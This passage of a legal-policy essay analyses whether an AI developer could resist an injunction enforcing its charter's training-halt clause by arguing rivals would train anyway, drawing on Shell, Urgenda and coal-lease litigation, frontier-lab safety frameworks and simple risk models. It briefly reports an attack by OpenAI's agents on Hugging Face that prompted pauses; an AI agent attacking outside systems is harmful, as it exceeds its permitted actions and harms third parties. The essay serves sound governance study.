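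A could also borrow an argument from property law. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a restriction on the use of land because the neighborhood has changed so much that the restriction no longer serves its purpose. For example, a rule that a plot may hold only a house is of little use if factories now surround the plot. A would argue that its clause made sense when it led the field, but no longer serves its purpose now that four rivals are equally capable.

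Whether this defense works depends on the clause's purpose. If its stated purpose in the charter is to prevent the world's first dangerous model, rivals could make it pointless. If the purpose is to keep this company from training before evaluators have finished their work, the clause is as useful as it was before. A would also have to explain why competition counts as a change, since the people who wrote the clause presumably knew that other companies trained AI models.

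If a promise in A's charter has become foolish, the ordinary solution is for the board to propose an amendment and the stockholders to vote on it. A judge who refused to enforce the clause because of the rivals would give the board the benefit of an amendment without having to win that vote. This seems to be the best reason for a Delaware judge to enforce the clause and leave A to persuade its investors. The reason is weaker if a small group of stockholders can block any amendment, or if the rivals are moving too fast for A to hold a vote in time.

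### Promises with an exception for competitors

A's clause does not mention rivals, but AI developers have often included exceptions for rivals' conduct in their safety commitments. Such an exception moves the argument about rivals from the remedy to the merits. If the exception applies, the company has broken no promise and there is nothing to enjoin. If it does not apply, the company will find it harder to cite the same rivals as a reason to refuse an injunction, because the commitment already specifies when their conduct matters.

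The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer has produced or released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened (a prediction that it will happen soon would not be enough) and conclude that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

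Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was looser about timing than OpenAI's policy. Under the 2025 versions, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures, or was about to. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. A developer in the position of *The Sunday Times* on July 12, with a rival about to do the same thing, could have used Anthropic's exception but not OpenAI's.

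In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy more thoroughly. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it committed Anthropic to delay development only in narrower circumstances, depending partly on whether it was ahead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, used the futility defense to justify changing the commitment, rather than to excuse breaking it, when he told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

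Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the company the most discretion. The February 2025 version described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. A stockholder would struggle to show that Google had broken such a commitment while any important rival had not adopted the measures.

By contrast, the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, can make a rival's progress a reason to stop. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. (The Charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) But the promise would be hard to enforce as worded, because a judge would have to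 decide which projects share OpenAI's values and how close they are, and the Charter leaves the details to later agreements.

All four documents are company policies. Despite its name, the OpenAI Charter is not a corporate charter, which Delaware judges treat as a contract. A company can normally revise a policy without asking its stockholders, as Anthropic did, but breaking a policy can still have legal consequences. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

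The binding corporate charters are more general. Anthropic's commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and requires directors to consider only that mission, not stockholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. Neither company is publicly known to have a clause like A's, which forbids a particular training run.

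A broad mission makes rivals' conduct relevant again. OpenAI's directors could say that they kept training because humanity would be worse off if a less careful company took the lead, and a judge would probably be reluctant to second-guess them. A's directors may believe this just as sincerely, but under their charter the answer does not depend on that belief.

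## What have courts decided when oil and coal companies said competitors would take their place?

Fossil-fuel producers have argued for years, much as A does, that if they stop, someone else will sell the same oil or coal and the climate will be no better off. Economists have testified on both sides, so the climate cases are probably courts' fullest test of substitution, meaning the extra activity competitors undertake because a court stopped the defendant. None of these rulings binds a Delaware court.

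Courts have rejected this argument more often than not. But a Dutch court accepted it in 2024, in the case that most resembles A's because private groups were asking a court to restrain a private company.

### Shell and the fuel it resells

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other groups sued Shell in The Hague. In May 2021 the district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030, based on an unwritten duty of care in Dutch law. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations and from customers burning its fuel, which the claimants put at about 95% of the total. For the customers' emissions, Shell had to make a serious effort rather than guarantee the result.

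Shell objected that competitors would take its place. The district court replied in paragraph 4.4.49 of its judgment that this would not help Shell even if true. It reasoned that Shell had to do its own part and that every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature. The court also doubted Shell's prediction because it thought limiting production does reduce emissions.

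The first of these replies is close to the rule about the Baltimore slaughterhouses, but it doesn't hold if a competitor sells the same fuel to the same customers, because then there is no reduction and no extra room in the budget.

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) set the order aside. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions and rejected Shell's view that only lawmakers can impose such a duty. But it could not find a percentage that applied to Shell. Even after Milieudefensie recalculated the figures, the experts' estimates of the necessary cut ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The court saw no threatened breach in Shell's own operations, because the company already planned a larger cut there than the claimants wanted and had already completed much of it.

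That was enough to dismiss the claim, but the court also considered whether an order about customers' emissions would work. If it would not, that could have been another reason to refuse the order.

Dutch law requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in the claim. In paragraph 7.102, the court explained that a judge can test this by comparing the situation with and without the order. If the order brings the claimant no actual benefit, the claim fails. This rule is closer to redressability in American federal courts than to Delaware's futility maxim, because a Dutch judge who finds no benefit must refuse the order.

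The result depended on where Shell got the fuel it sold. Only about a third of its customers' emissions came from oil and gas that Shell had produced. The other two-thirds came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. The 2021 order let Shell choose how to comply, and Milieudefensie had not challenged that part of it. On these figures, Shell could have met the whole target by giving up roughly two-thirds of its resale business, without closing any wells. Those producers would then have sold their fuel through another trader.

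The appeal court therefore tested the order by the least useful way Shell could obey it. Shell's economist, Richard Druce, cited Enron's bankruptcy as evidence. Enron had been a major oil and gas trader, but its collapse in 2001 affected the spot market for oil for only a few months. Druce inferred that other traders had taken over Enron's business and would take over Shell's too.

Milieudefensie answered that Shell's trading arm was much harder to replace than Enron. The trading arm has tankers, refineries and storage terminals, and it lends money to independent producers. The claimants also put Enron's margin at about $1 a barrel and Shell's 2022 margin at about $86. Their experts argued that a constraint anywhere between the well and the customer could raise the final price, which would lead people to burn less.

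The court was not persuaded. Shell could stop selling the fuel while its trading arm kept renting ships and storage to whoever sold it instead. The $86 also covered the cost of exploring for and producing oil, so it was not comparable with a trader's margin. And the experts had not explained how limiting one company's sales would raise prices for consumers.

In paragraph 7.106, the court accepted that any reduction in emissions helps the climate, but held that an order against one company does not necessarily reduce emissions. It found that Milieudefensie had not given enough reason to think that limiting Shell's sales would reduce them. The claimants therefore had the burden of proof, which probably mattered a great deal, because a case study of one bankruptcy is thin evidence that competitors would replace all of Shell's sales, and Shell did not have to prove that they would.

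Milieudefensie had also argued that the order would send a message to the rest of the industry and make its investors more cautious. In paragraph 7.109, the court called this effect "too speculative" and too remote from Shell's own conduct to justify an order.

A commentary from the University of Amsterdam (2024) questions the appeal court's assumption that Shell would comply with the 2021 order by giving up resale. If everyone knows in advance that this would achieve nothing, it is hard to see how it could count as a serious effort. On that reading, the order never allowed the empty compliance that the court cited in rejecting it. The commentary adds that Milieudefensie's interest was partly one of principle, which depends less on results.

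### Opening new fields

The appeal court took a different view of new oil and gas fields (from paragraph 7.58). Shell planned to spend about $40 billion on producing oil and gas between 2023 and 2025, and another $60 billion by 2030. More than half was for fields not yet producing.

A new field brings to market fuel that would otherwise stay in the ground, at least for a while. It also makes later cuts harder, because most of the cost comes at the start. Once a company has built the wells and pipelines, it can keep pumping cheaply for decades, and the low price makes it hard for cleaner energy to compete. Shell did not dispute that this effect, known as carbon lock-in, could occur. The court thought it plausible that the world must limit supply as well as demand, and wrote that Shell's planned investments "may be at odds" with its duty of care.

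Competitors can also replace a lost trader more easily than a lost field. If a trader leaves, another only has to deliver fuel that already exists. If a field is left undeveloped, another producer has to find and extract more oil, usually at a higher cost, so the price rises a little and some buyers use less.

Milieudefensie's experts estimated that if the United States stopped issuing licenses for new extraction, the world would burn 20 to 60 fewer barrels of oil for every 100 that Americans did not produce. Other producers would supply the remaining 40 to 80. The court did not reject the estimate, but it said in paragraph 7.107 that a limit on production across a country as large as the United States showed little about a limit on one company's sales.

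The court never had to decide whether the new fields were unlawful, because the claimants had asked for a percentage cut in emissions, not a ban on investment. AFP's *Dutch climate group launches new case against Shell* (2025) reports that Milieudefensie announced a new suit in May 2025 to stop Shell from investing in new oil and gas fields. The group filed it in April 2026. *Background of the Shell litigation*, an analysis by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, suggests that Milieudefensie sharpened its strategy in response to the appeal court's doubts. Shell has decisive control over its decisions to invest in new production, and it could not comply with a ban on such investment by handing some trading contracts to a competitor.

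In the new suit, Shell can still argue that other companies will develop more fields if it develops fewer, and the estimate for the whole United States may not apply to one producer. But the claimants would start with evidence that limiting production usually has some effect. They had no such evidence about limiting resale.

### Energy shortages and fuel for armies

Milieudefensie appealed against the 2024 judgment in February 2025, arguing that the court had applied "too narrow a standard" (Bloomberg Law, *Shell's Victory Over Emission Cuts Challenged at Top Dutch Court*, 2025). The Dutch Supreme Court heard the parties on May 22, 2026. Shell says a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive (AFP, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026), and it repeated that lawmakers rather than courts should set limits on companies (Insurance Journal, 2026).

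Shell has also made an argument about security. According to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, the company warns that a reduction target could cause energy shortages or leave the armed forces short of fuel. The Energy Republic's *Shell climate case* quotes a similar public statement by Kapinga, speaking for Shell, that people would stop supporting climate action if their basic energy needs went unmet.

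Milieudefensie calls the warnings scare tactics and says that Shell has given no figures to support them. Europe's armed forces account for about 1% of the continent's emissions, so Shell could cut its total emissions heavily and still supply its military customers in full. The group adds that climate change itself threatens security. In *Shell's contradictions and our response*, Milieudefensie argues that phasing out oil and gas would improve energy security, and that Shell creates part of the demand it claims only to meet.

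The 1% figure is a fairly good response to the claim about military fuel, provided Shell may choose which customers to serve first. It does not address the wider claim about shortages, because households and factories use far more fuel than armies do.

Shell's own argument that competitors would take its place may be a better answer. If other suppliers would replace whatever Shell stopped selling, an army could buy its fuel from them. Shell could try to reconcile the two claims by saying that giving up resale would change nothing, while closing wells would cause shortages. But the 2021 order allowed Shell to comply by giving up resale, so any shortage would result from Shell's choice to close wells instead. The two claims would be more consistent if a new order required Shell to produce less.

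Milieudefensie expected an opinion from the advocate general, an independent adviser to the Supreme Court, by the end of 2026, and a judgment in the first half of 2027. There was no sign of a published opinion by early December. The Supreme Court reviews questions of law and generally does not revisit findings of fact, so it is unlikely to decide whether other traders would replace Shell. But it could decide that the appeal court asked the wrong question or expected too much proof from the claimants.

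### Governments that blamed other emitters

The Dutch Supreme Court considered a related argument in *Urgenda* (2019), when it upheld an order that the Dutch government cut national emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government had argued that the Netherlands produced a tiny share of the world's emissions and could not solve climate change alone. The court held that each country must do its part, and that no reduction is negligible because all emissions use up the same carbon budget.

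The government had also argued that stricter Dutch limits would push companies to move production abroad. The appeal court had earlier found that the government had not substantiated this risk. In effect, the government had to support its substitution argument with evidence, whereas in the Shell case the claimants had to show that substitution would not cancel the benefit.

The two decisions may be consistent. Shell could reduce the emissions attributed to it just by dropping out of a chain of traders, while the Dutch government had to reduce emissions within a whole country. But Milieudefensie can reasonably argue from the contrast that the appeal court put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

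In *Held v. Montana* (2024), sixteen young people argued that a state law violated their right to a clean and healthful environment under Montana's constitution. The law stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as mines and power plants. The state argued that its emissions were too small to affect the climate, so striking down the law would not help the plaintiffs. The Montana Supreme Court rejected this argument and held the law unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs could enforce their right against the state without first showing that everyone else would stop emitting.

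In *Held*, the plaintiffs had to prove at trial that Montana's emissions contributed to their injuries. Once they had shown that the law infringed a constitutional right, the state had to justify the law. The state's evidence was mostly about how small Montana's share of emissions was, rather than who would replace its coal and oil, and the trial judge gave no weight to the state's economist. *Held* is therefore a weak precedent on market substitution. It better supports the idea that a promise can bind one government whatever other governments do. A's stockholders would make a similar argument about their charter.

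### Coal that someone else would dig up

American judges have looked more closely at the economics of substitution when reviewing federal agencies' decisions. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), environmental groups challenged four Wyoming coal leases for mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, had concluded that emissions would be the same whether or not it granted the leases, because power companies would buy equivalent coal elsewhere.

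The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several western states, called this assumption irrational. Coal from these mines is cheap, so if it became unavailable, other coal would probably cost more and some power plants would switch to another fuel. The agency had cited only its own statements to show that other mines could fill a gap of some 230 million tons a year at a similar price.

The environmental groups had the overall burden of showing that the agency had acted arbitrarily. But an agency must point to support for its conclusions, and once the court found none, the groups did not need to prove how much coal other mines would supply. Their victory was limited because the court told the agency to redo its analysis but left the leases in force.

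The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast and Alaska, went further in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020). A federal agency had approved an offshore oil project in the Arctic after predicting that emissions would be slightly higher without it, because foreign producers with weaker environmental standards would supply the oil instead. Unlike the agency in the coal case, it had used a market model. But the court set the approval aside because the model left out how foreign consumers would respond to higher prices, which would lead them to burn less oil if the project did not go ahead.

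A's directors might similarly predict that stopping A would make the world less safe because less careful developers would win its customers. The lesson of *Bernhardt* is that such a prediction has to count everything that changes when the project stops, including the changes that favor stopping it.

The Hague Court of Appeal was less demanding when Shell made this kind of argument. If Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn coal, Shell's recorded emissions rise, but global emissions may fall. The court used this example to explain why a uniform 45% cut did not suit Shell, and it did not require the company to prove that its gas had reduced emissions overall.

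The two American rulings have lost some force since *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). In that case, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies' environmental reviews, and held that an agency may leave out the effects of separate projects. An agency could now probably defend a modest analysis of substitution more easily, although an assumption with no support should still be vulnerable.

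In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), the company wanted to open a coal mine near a small town in New South Wales, Australia. It argued that if the court refused permission, steelmakers would get their coal from other mines, perhaps in India or Indonesia. Chief Judge Preston of the state's Land and Environment Court replied that this was not certain, because governments elsewhere might refuse new mines too. He added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might cause the same impact somewhere else.

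Preston was deciding afresh whether to approve the mine, so in practice the company had to persuade him. Its evidence showed that the world would still need coal for steel, but not that any particular mine would open in this one's place. Preston would have refused the mine anyway for its effects on the landscape and the town, so the case is a weaker climate precedent than people sometimes suggest.

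Other Australian judges have accepted the argument. In *Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith* (2016), the Queensland Court of Appeal upheld a decision that treated a very large coal mine as making no difference to global emissions from burning coal. A lower court had heard evidence about the coal market and found that power stations would burn the same amount of coal with or without the mine. The appeal judges held that the lower court was entitled to rely on that finding.

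Whether the argument succeeded therefore depended partly on who had to support it:

| Case | What the order or refusal would limit | Who had to support a claim about substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | A country's emissions | The government | Order upheld |
| *WildEarth* | Four coal leases | The agency | New analysis required, leases left in force |
| *Bernhardt* | One offshore oil project | The agency | Approval set aside |
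| *Gloucester* | One coal mine | The company, in practice | Permission refused |
| The Hague Court of Appeal in *Shell* | One company's emissions, including those from fuel it resells | The claimants | Claim dismissed |

Two European rulings from 2026 show courts becoming stricter with producers, though they deal less directly with competitors. On June 25, a Paris court ruled that the French oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce when they burn its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The ruling rejects the argument, as the Hague appeal judges had, that producers need not concern themselves with their customers' emissions. But a company can count those emissions without anyone having to prove who would have sold the fuel instead, a question that an order to sell less would raise.

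On November 13, the Norwegian Supreme Court invalidated the approvals for production from three oilfields. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, analyzes what the judgment requires of environmental impact assessments and finds both advances and setbacks. Like the American agency cases, the judgment concerns what a government must study before it lets a company produce, and it does not establish that one private party can make another stop producing.

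### Is a training run more like resale or production?

Some AI companies are in roughly the position of Shell's traders. A firm that sells a writing assistant built on another developer's model is reselling something that already exists. If a court stopped the firm, its customers could use the same model through a different app.

A is making a new model, so its training run is more like a new oilfield. It also resembles carbon lock-in in some ways, because training is expensive but A can then answer each request fairly cheaply, which gives it a reason to keep the model in use. (But a model may be out of date within a year, while an oilfield can produce for decades.) A's stockholders could therefore argue that the *Shell* judgment supports them on production, and that A can rely only on the part about resale.

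The comparison with oil production partly favors A. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, so a competitor that wants to replace it has to extract another. A rival that has trained one model can offer it to A's customers without training a second, as long as it has enough chips to run it. Rivals could therefore replace A more completely than other oil producers would replace a missing supply of oil, which is 40 to 80 barrels in every 100. A's four rivals had also decided to train before anyone sued A, so A does not need to show that they would do more in its absence.

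A ton of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so the *Urgenda* court could say that every reduction helps. Stopping one AI developer could also reduce the harm if the stockholders fear an accident with each separate model, but it may not if they fear the spread of a dangerous capability. Enron's competitors needed a few months to replace it. A delay that short doesn't help the climate, but it could help the evaluators checking A's safeguards.

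If the stockholders argue that the order would make the world safer, they would have to prove it, as Milieudefensie had to, because A is not a public agency that must give reasons for its decisions. They should also not rely on the order persuading other developers to slow down, since a Delaware judge might well find that as speculative as the Dutch judges did.

The plaintiffs have two advantages over Milieudefensie, though. They are asking A to stop one training run, and A cannot comply by giving up some other part of its business. They can also sue over the broken promise in the charter, in which case even the Dutch court's comparison of the world with and without the order would favor them.

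## Would rivals cancel the effect of stopping one AI developer?

A makes two claims when it tells the judge that its rivals will train anyway. The first is about what the rivals already plan to do. If a rival was always going to start a run in March, the danger from that run exists with or without an order against A. The second is about substitution. If stopping A leaves the rival more customers, researchers or chips, the rival might start in January instead or train a bigger model. That extra danger can outweigh the order's benefit.

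The rivals' existing plans add no danger, but they may mean the order has little benefit to begin with. This depends on how the disaster would happen, as two simple models with made-up numbers show.

### If each run is a separate danger

An earlier example gave each of five developers a separate 1% chance of causing a disaster. If each developer's chance is 2% instead, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If A stops, that chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, a drop of 1.8 percentage points, or about a fifth.

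A's clause would not stop A from training permanently, because A may train once evaluators have verified its safeguards. If the safeguards halve A's own risk to 1%, the total risk would be 8.7%. That is a smaller reduction than if A never trained, but rivals would not cancel it just by continuing as planned.

Stopping A would reduce the risk by less if all the models shared a flaw. If half of each developer's 2% risk comes from a single flaw in a method all five use, the total risk is about 5.9% with A and 4.9% without, a difference of only one percentage point.

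To show a shared flaw, A would need evidence that the companies' models would fail together. A might cite *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that incidents similar to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. But several companies would also be likely to have their own incidents at different times if each company's models were separately dangerous.

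### If the danger starts with whoever gets there first

The stockholders may instead fear a particular capability, such as designing a new virus, that does its damage once any developer's model has it. If A would reach that capability in six months and its nearest rival in nine, stopping A would delay the harm by three months. There would be no delay if a rival were already going to reach it before A.

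A short halt causes less delay. If evaluators need two months to verify the safeguards, A still gets there before its rival, in month eight. The delay is therefore the length of the halt or of A's lead, whichever is shorter.

A might not stay two months behind for long, because its researchers can keep working during a halt. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had delayed training of its own (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks and applies to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text (Parekh (2026), *AI*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that such a delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days if other research continues,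 though he adds that his group's model probably understates the effect a little.

A's clause is stricter than Anthropic's delay because A could not cross the stated capability level by another route during the halt. But Lifland's estimate suggests that A might make up most of the lost time afterwards.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has argued that restraint by one company could do much more. He wrote that if the laboratory with the best model agreed not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could, the frontier would by definition not advance. (He was pointing out what he saw as an inconsistency in Anthropic's position and does not favor a slowdown himself.) This works only until another laboratory overtakes that model. Willison's rule would then apply to the new leader, but an order against A would still bind only A.

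Suppose the capability has a 10% chance of leading to disaster if someone reaches it in month six, and each extra month of preparation lowers that risk by one percentage point. A three-month delay would then lower it to 7%. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models more reliably do what people intend. Three months is between an eighth and a quarter of the time he described.

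### How long is the lead?

The clearest public figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the closed models that leading companies keep on their own servers. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

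The gap seems to be wider for at least one dangerous ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the stockholders fear cyberattacks, these figures are more useful to them than a general index.

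A gap of a few months can also mean a larger difference in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before. The four-month gap came to eight points on that index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A's lead over its nearest rival may be much shorter than any of these gaps, because that rival may have a closed model too. Figures recently published by two leading companies could give a court some help. OpenAI released a curve of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts and compresses text after the first stage of training. Anthropic answered with its own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026).

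Kaplan warns that loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in the abilities the stockholders fear.

Companies also have models they have not released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report refers to two internal models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories and proposes measures that would show more.

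Even good access may not settle the question. The independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A judge can read such evidence under seal, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

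This uncertainty probably hurts the stockholders more than A, because the stockholders have to show that refusing the order would cause harm. The rivals are not parties to the case and will resist handing over their secrets. But A probably has internal estimates of when competitors will match it, and the stockholders should ask for those first.

### Do rivals need the leader?

The present gap between the stopped developer and its rivals may be a poor guide to how fast the rivals would move without it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an essay about competition between countries, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue for asking what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers have their own chips, researchers and data, but they also benefit from American work through smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees and distillation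 (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Suppose A's rival would finish a comparable model in month nine only because it planned to learn from the model A finishes in month six. If halting A delays the rival by two months, the rival finishes in month eleven, and stopping A delays the arrival of such a model by five months instead of three. But the rival could also learn from other leading models, so losing A's might slow it very little.

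Willison reports that Anthropic has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". A developer that tells the government its competitors are copying its models will have a harder time arguing in court that they would advance just as fast without it.

Rivals might also catch up by using better methods. Kaplan wrote that improved algorithms have dominated recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Rivals may therefore need less hardware than outsiders assume, which helps A's futility defense. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and if a halt led A to give up rented chips, a rival could use them for its own experiments.

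A could argue that its researchers would leave for companies that were still training, but there is little evidence for this. Some researchers may instead prefer an employer that stops. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), though one resignation is weak evidence.

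Customers can switch to rivals. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid growth. But a halt to training does not take A's existing models off the market. Customers would have reason to leave only as those models fell behind, so a halt of a few weeks should lead far fewer of them to switch than a halt of a year.

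### When would the order make things worse?

An order could increase the danger if it made the rivals more reckless. They might rush to win A's customers, or lose a careful competitor whose example had restrained them. In the model with separate accidents, the result depends on how much riskier they become:

| A's own risk | Total if A trains | Total if A stops and each rival stays at 2% | Risk per rival above which stopping A backfires |
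|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.8% | about 2.25% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | about 2.5% |
| 4% | 11.5% | 7.8% | about 3% |

As a rule of thumb, the order backfires if the risk from each of the four rivals rises by more than a quarter of the risk A would have added. If only one rival became more reckless, its risk would have to rise from 2% to about 4% to cancel the benefit of stopping A when A's risk is also 2%.

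The table shows why A will want to present itself as the careful developer. The safer A's own run is, the less an order gains by stopping it, and the less substitution it takes to cancel that gain. But in this case A started training before evaluators had verified the safeguards its own charter requires, so it is poorly placed to claim that it is careful.

In the model where the first arrival matters, the order delays that arrival by three months and lowers the risk from 10% to 7%. But if the rival is less careful, and the risk is four points higher whenever it arrives first, the order raises the risk to 11%. If the rival also gains A's customers and arrives a month sooner, the risk rises to 12%. If the rival had instead depended on A's model and now arrives in month eleven, the order lowers the risk to 9%.

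Amodei has made the best-known argument for keeping a careful company in front. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good safety practices. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better when Anthropic leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

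This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and it doesn't measure how much safer the competitors became. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing makes others race too, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees on the second point, writing in a footnote that the effect is weaker, but still exists, when a company is not leading.

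A would find it hard to argue that a halt would end its safety research, because in his September essay Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A's researchers could keep studying existing models. They would lose the chance to study the next one, which might behave differently, but rivals' training runs would not give them that chance either.

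To show that the order would backfire, A would therefore have to prove that its rivals' behavior would change a fair amount. In the simplest case, all four would have to become a quarter more dangerous because A stopped, perhaps for only a few months. That could happen if A were much more careful than the others and its customers moved to an open-weight model whose users can remove the safeguards, but A would have to show that this was likely.

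### What have developers said about stopping alone?

A's lawyers will have plenty of statements to quote. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress.

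The letter helps A less than it first seems to, because competitive pressure explains why companies do not stop but does not show that stopping would do no good. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. A player who cooperates alone loses out, but the other player gains from it. If AI companies are in that position, A's lawyers can argue hardship to A, but a Delaware court gives little weight to hardship that comes from keeping one's own promise.

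Anthropic has made the futility argument more directly. The July 2026 version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The least careful developers "would set the pace", and responsible ones could no longer do safety research or advance the public benefit. Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, says that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world needs.

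Amodei's November essay goes further and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first two are public-interest arguments that apply more to a general halt than to stopping one company's run. The third depends on the company having the right safeguards, which A's evaluators have not yet confirmed.

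The stockholders can quote the same documents. Anthropic says in its policy that the situation it warns about "has not yet arisen". When Anthropic is clearly ahead, it commits to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the second model's result, that stopping the leader is useful for about as long as the lead lasts. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

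Companies have also paused voluntarily. According to the July Axios article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its own training. OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September. Counting Anthropic's delay, companies made three voluntary pauses in about five months, presumably because they thought the pauses would achieve something.

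A can answer that the companies themselves chose when to pause and could resume whenever a rival got too close. It might also say that they paused to fix particular faults, as OpenAI seems to have done in July. But A's clause serves a similar purpose, and A can end the halt by getting its safeguards verified.

These statements come from other companies, so none of them binds A. A judge could take them as informed opinion, but those companies have a financial interest in not having to stop alone, and most of the statements don't describe a measured effect. If A's own executives have said similar things, the stockholders can use those remarks against it. A would do better to call a witness who can defend the predictions under cross-examination.

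### Would other developers follow?

An order would do much more good if it led other developers to slow down too, and several have said they want to. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favorably to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies individually adopt "common limits" on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

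Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A court order could help verify that A had stopped, because the order is public and A risks contempt if it secretly keeps training. But Anthropic's condition covers the other frontier developers as a group, so one company's halt would not meet it while three or four others were still training.

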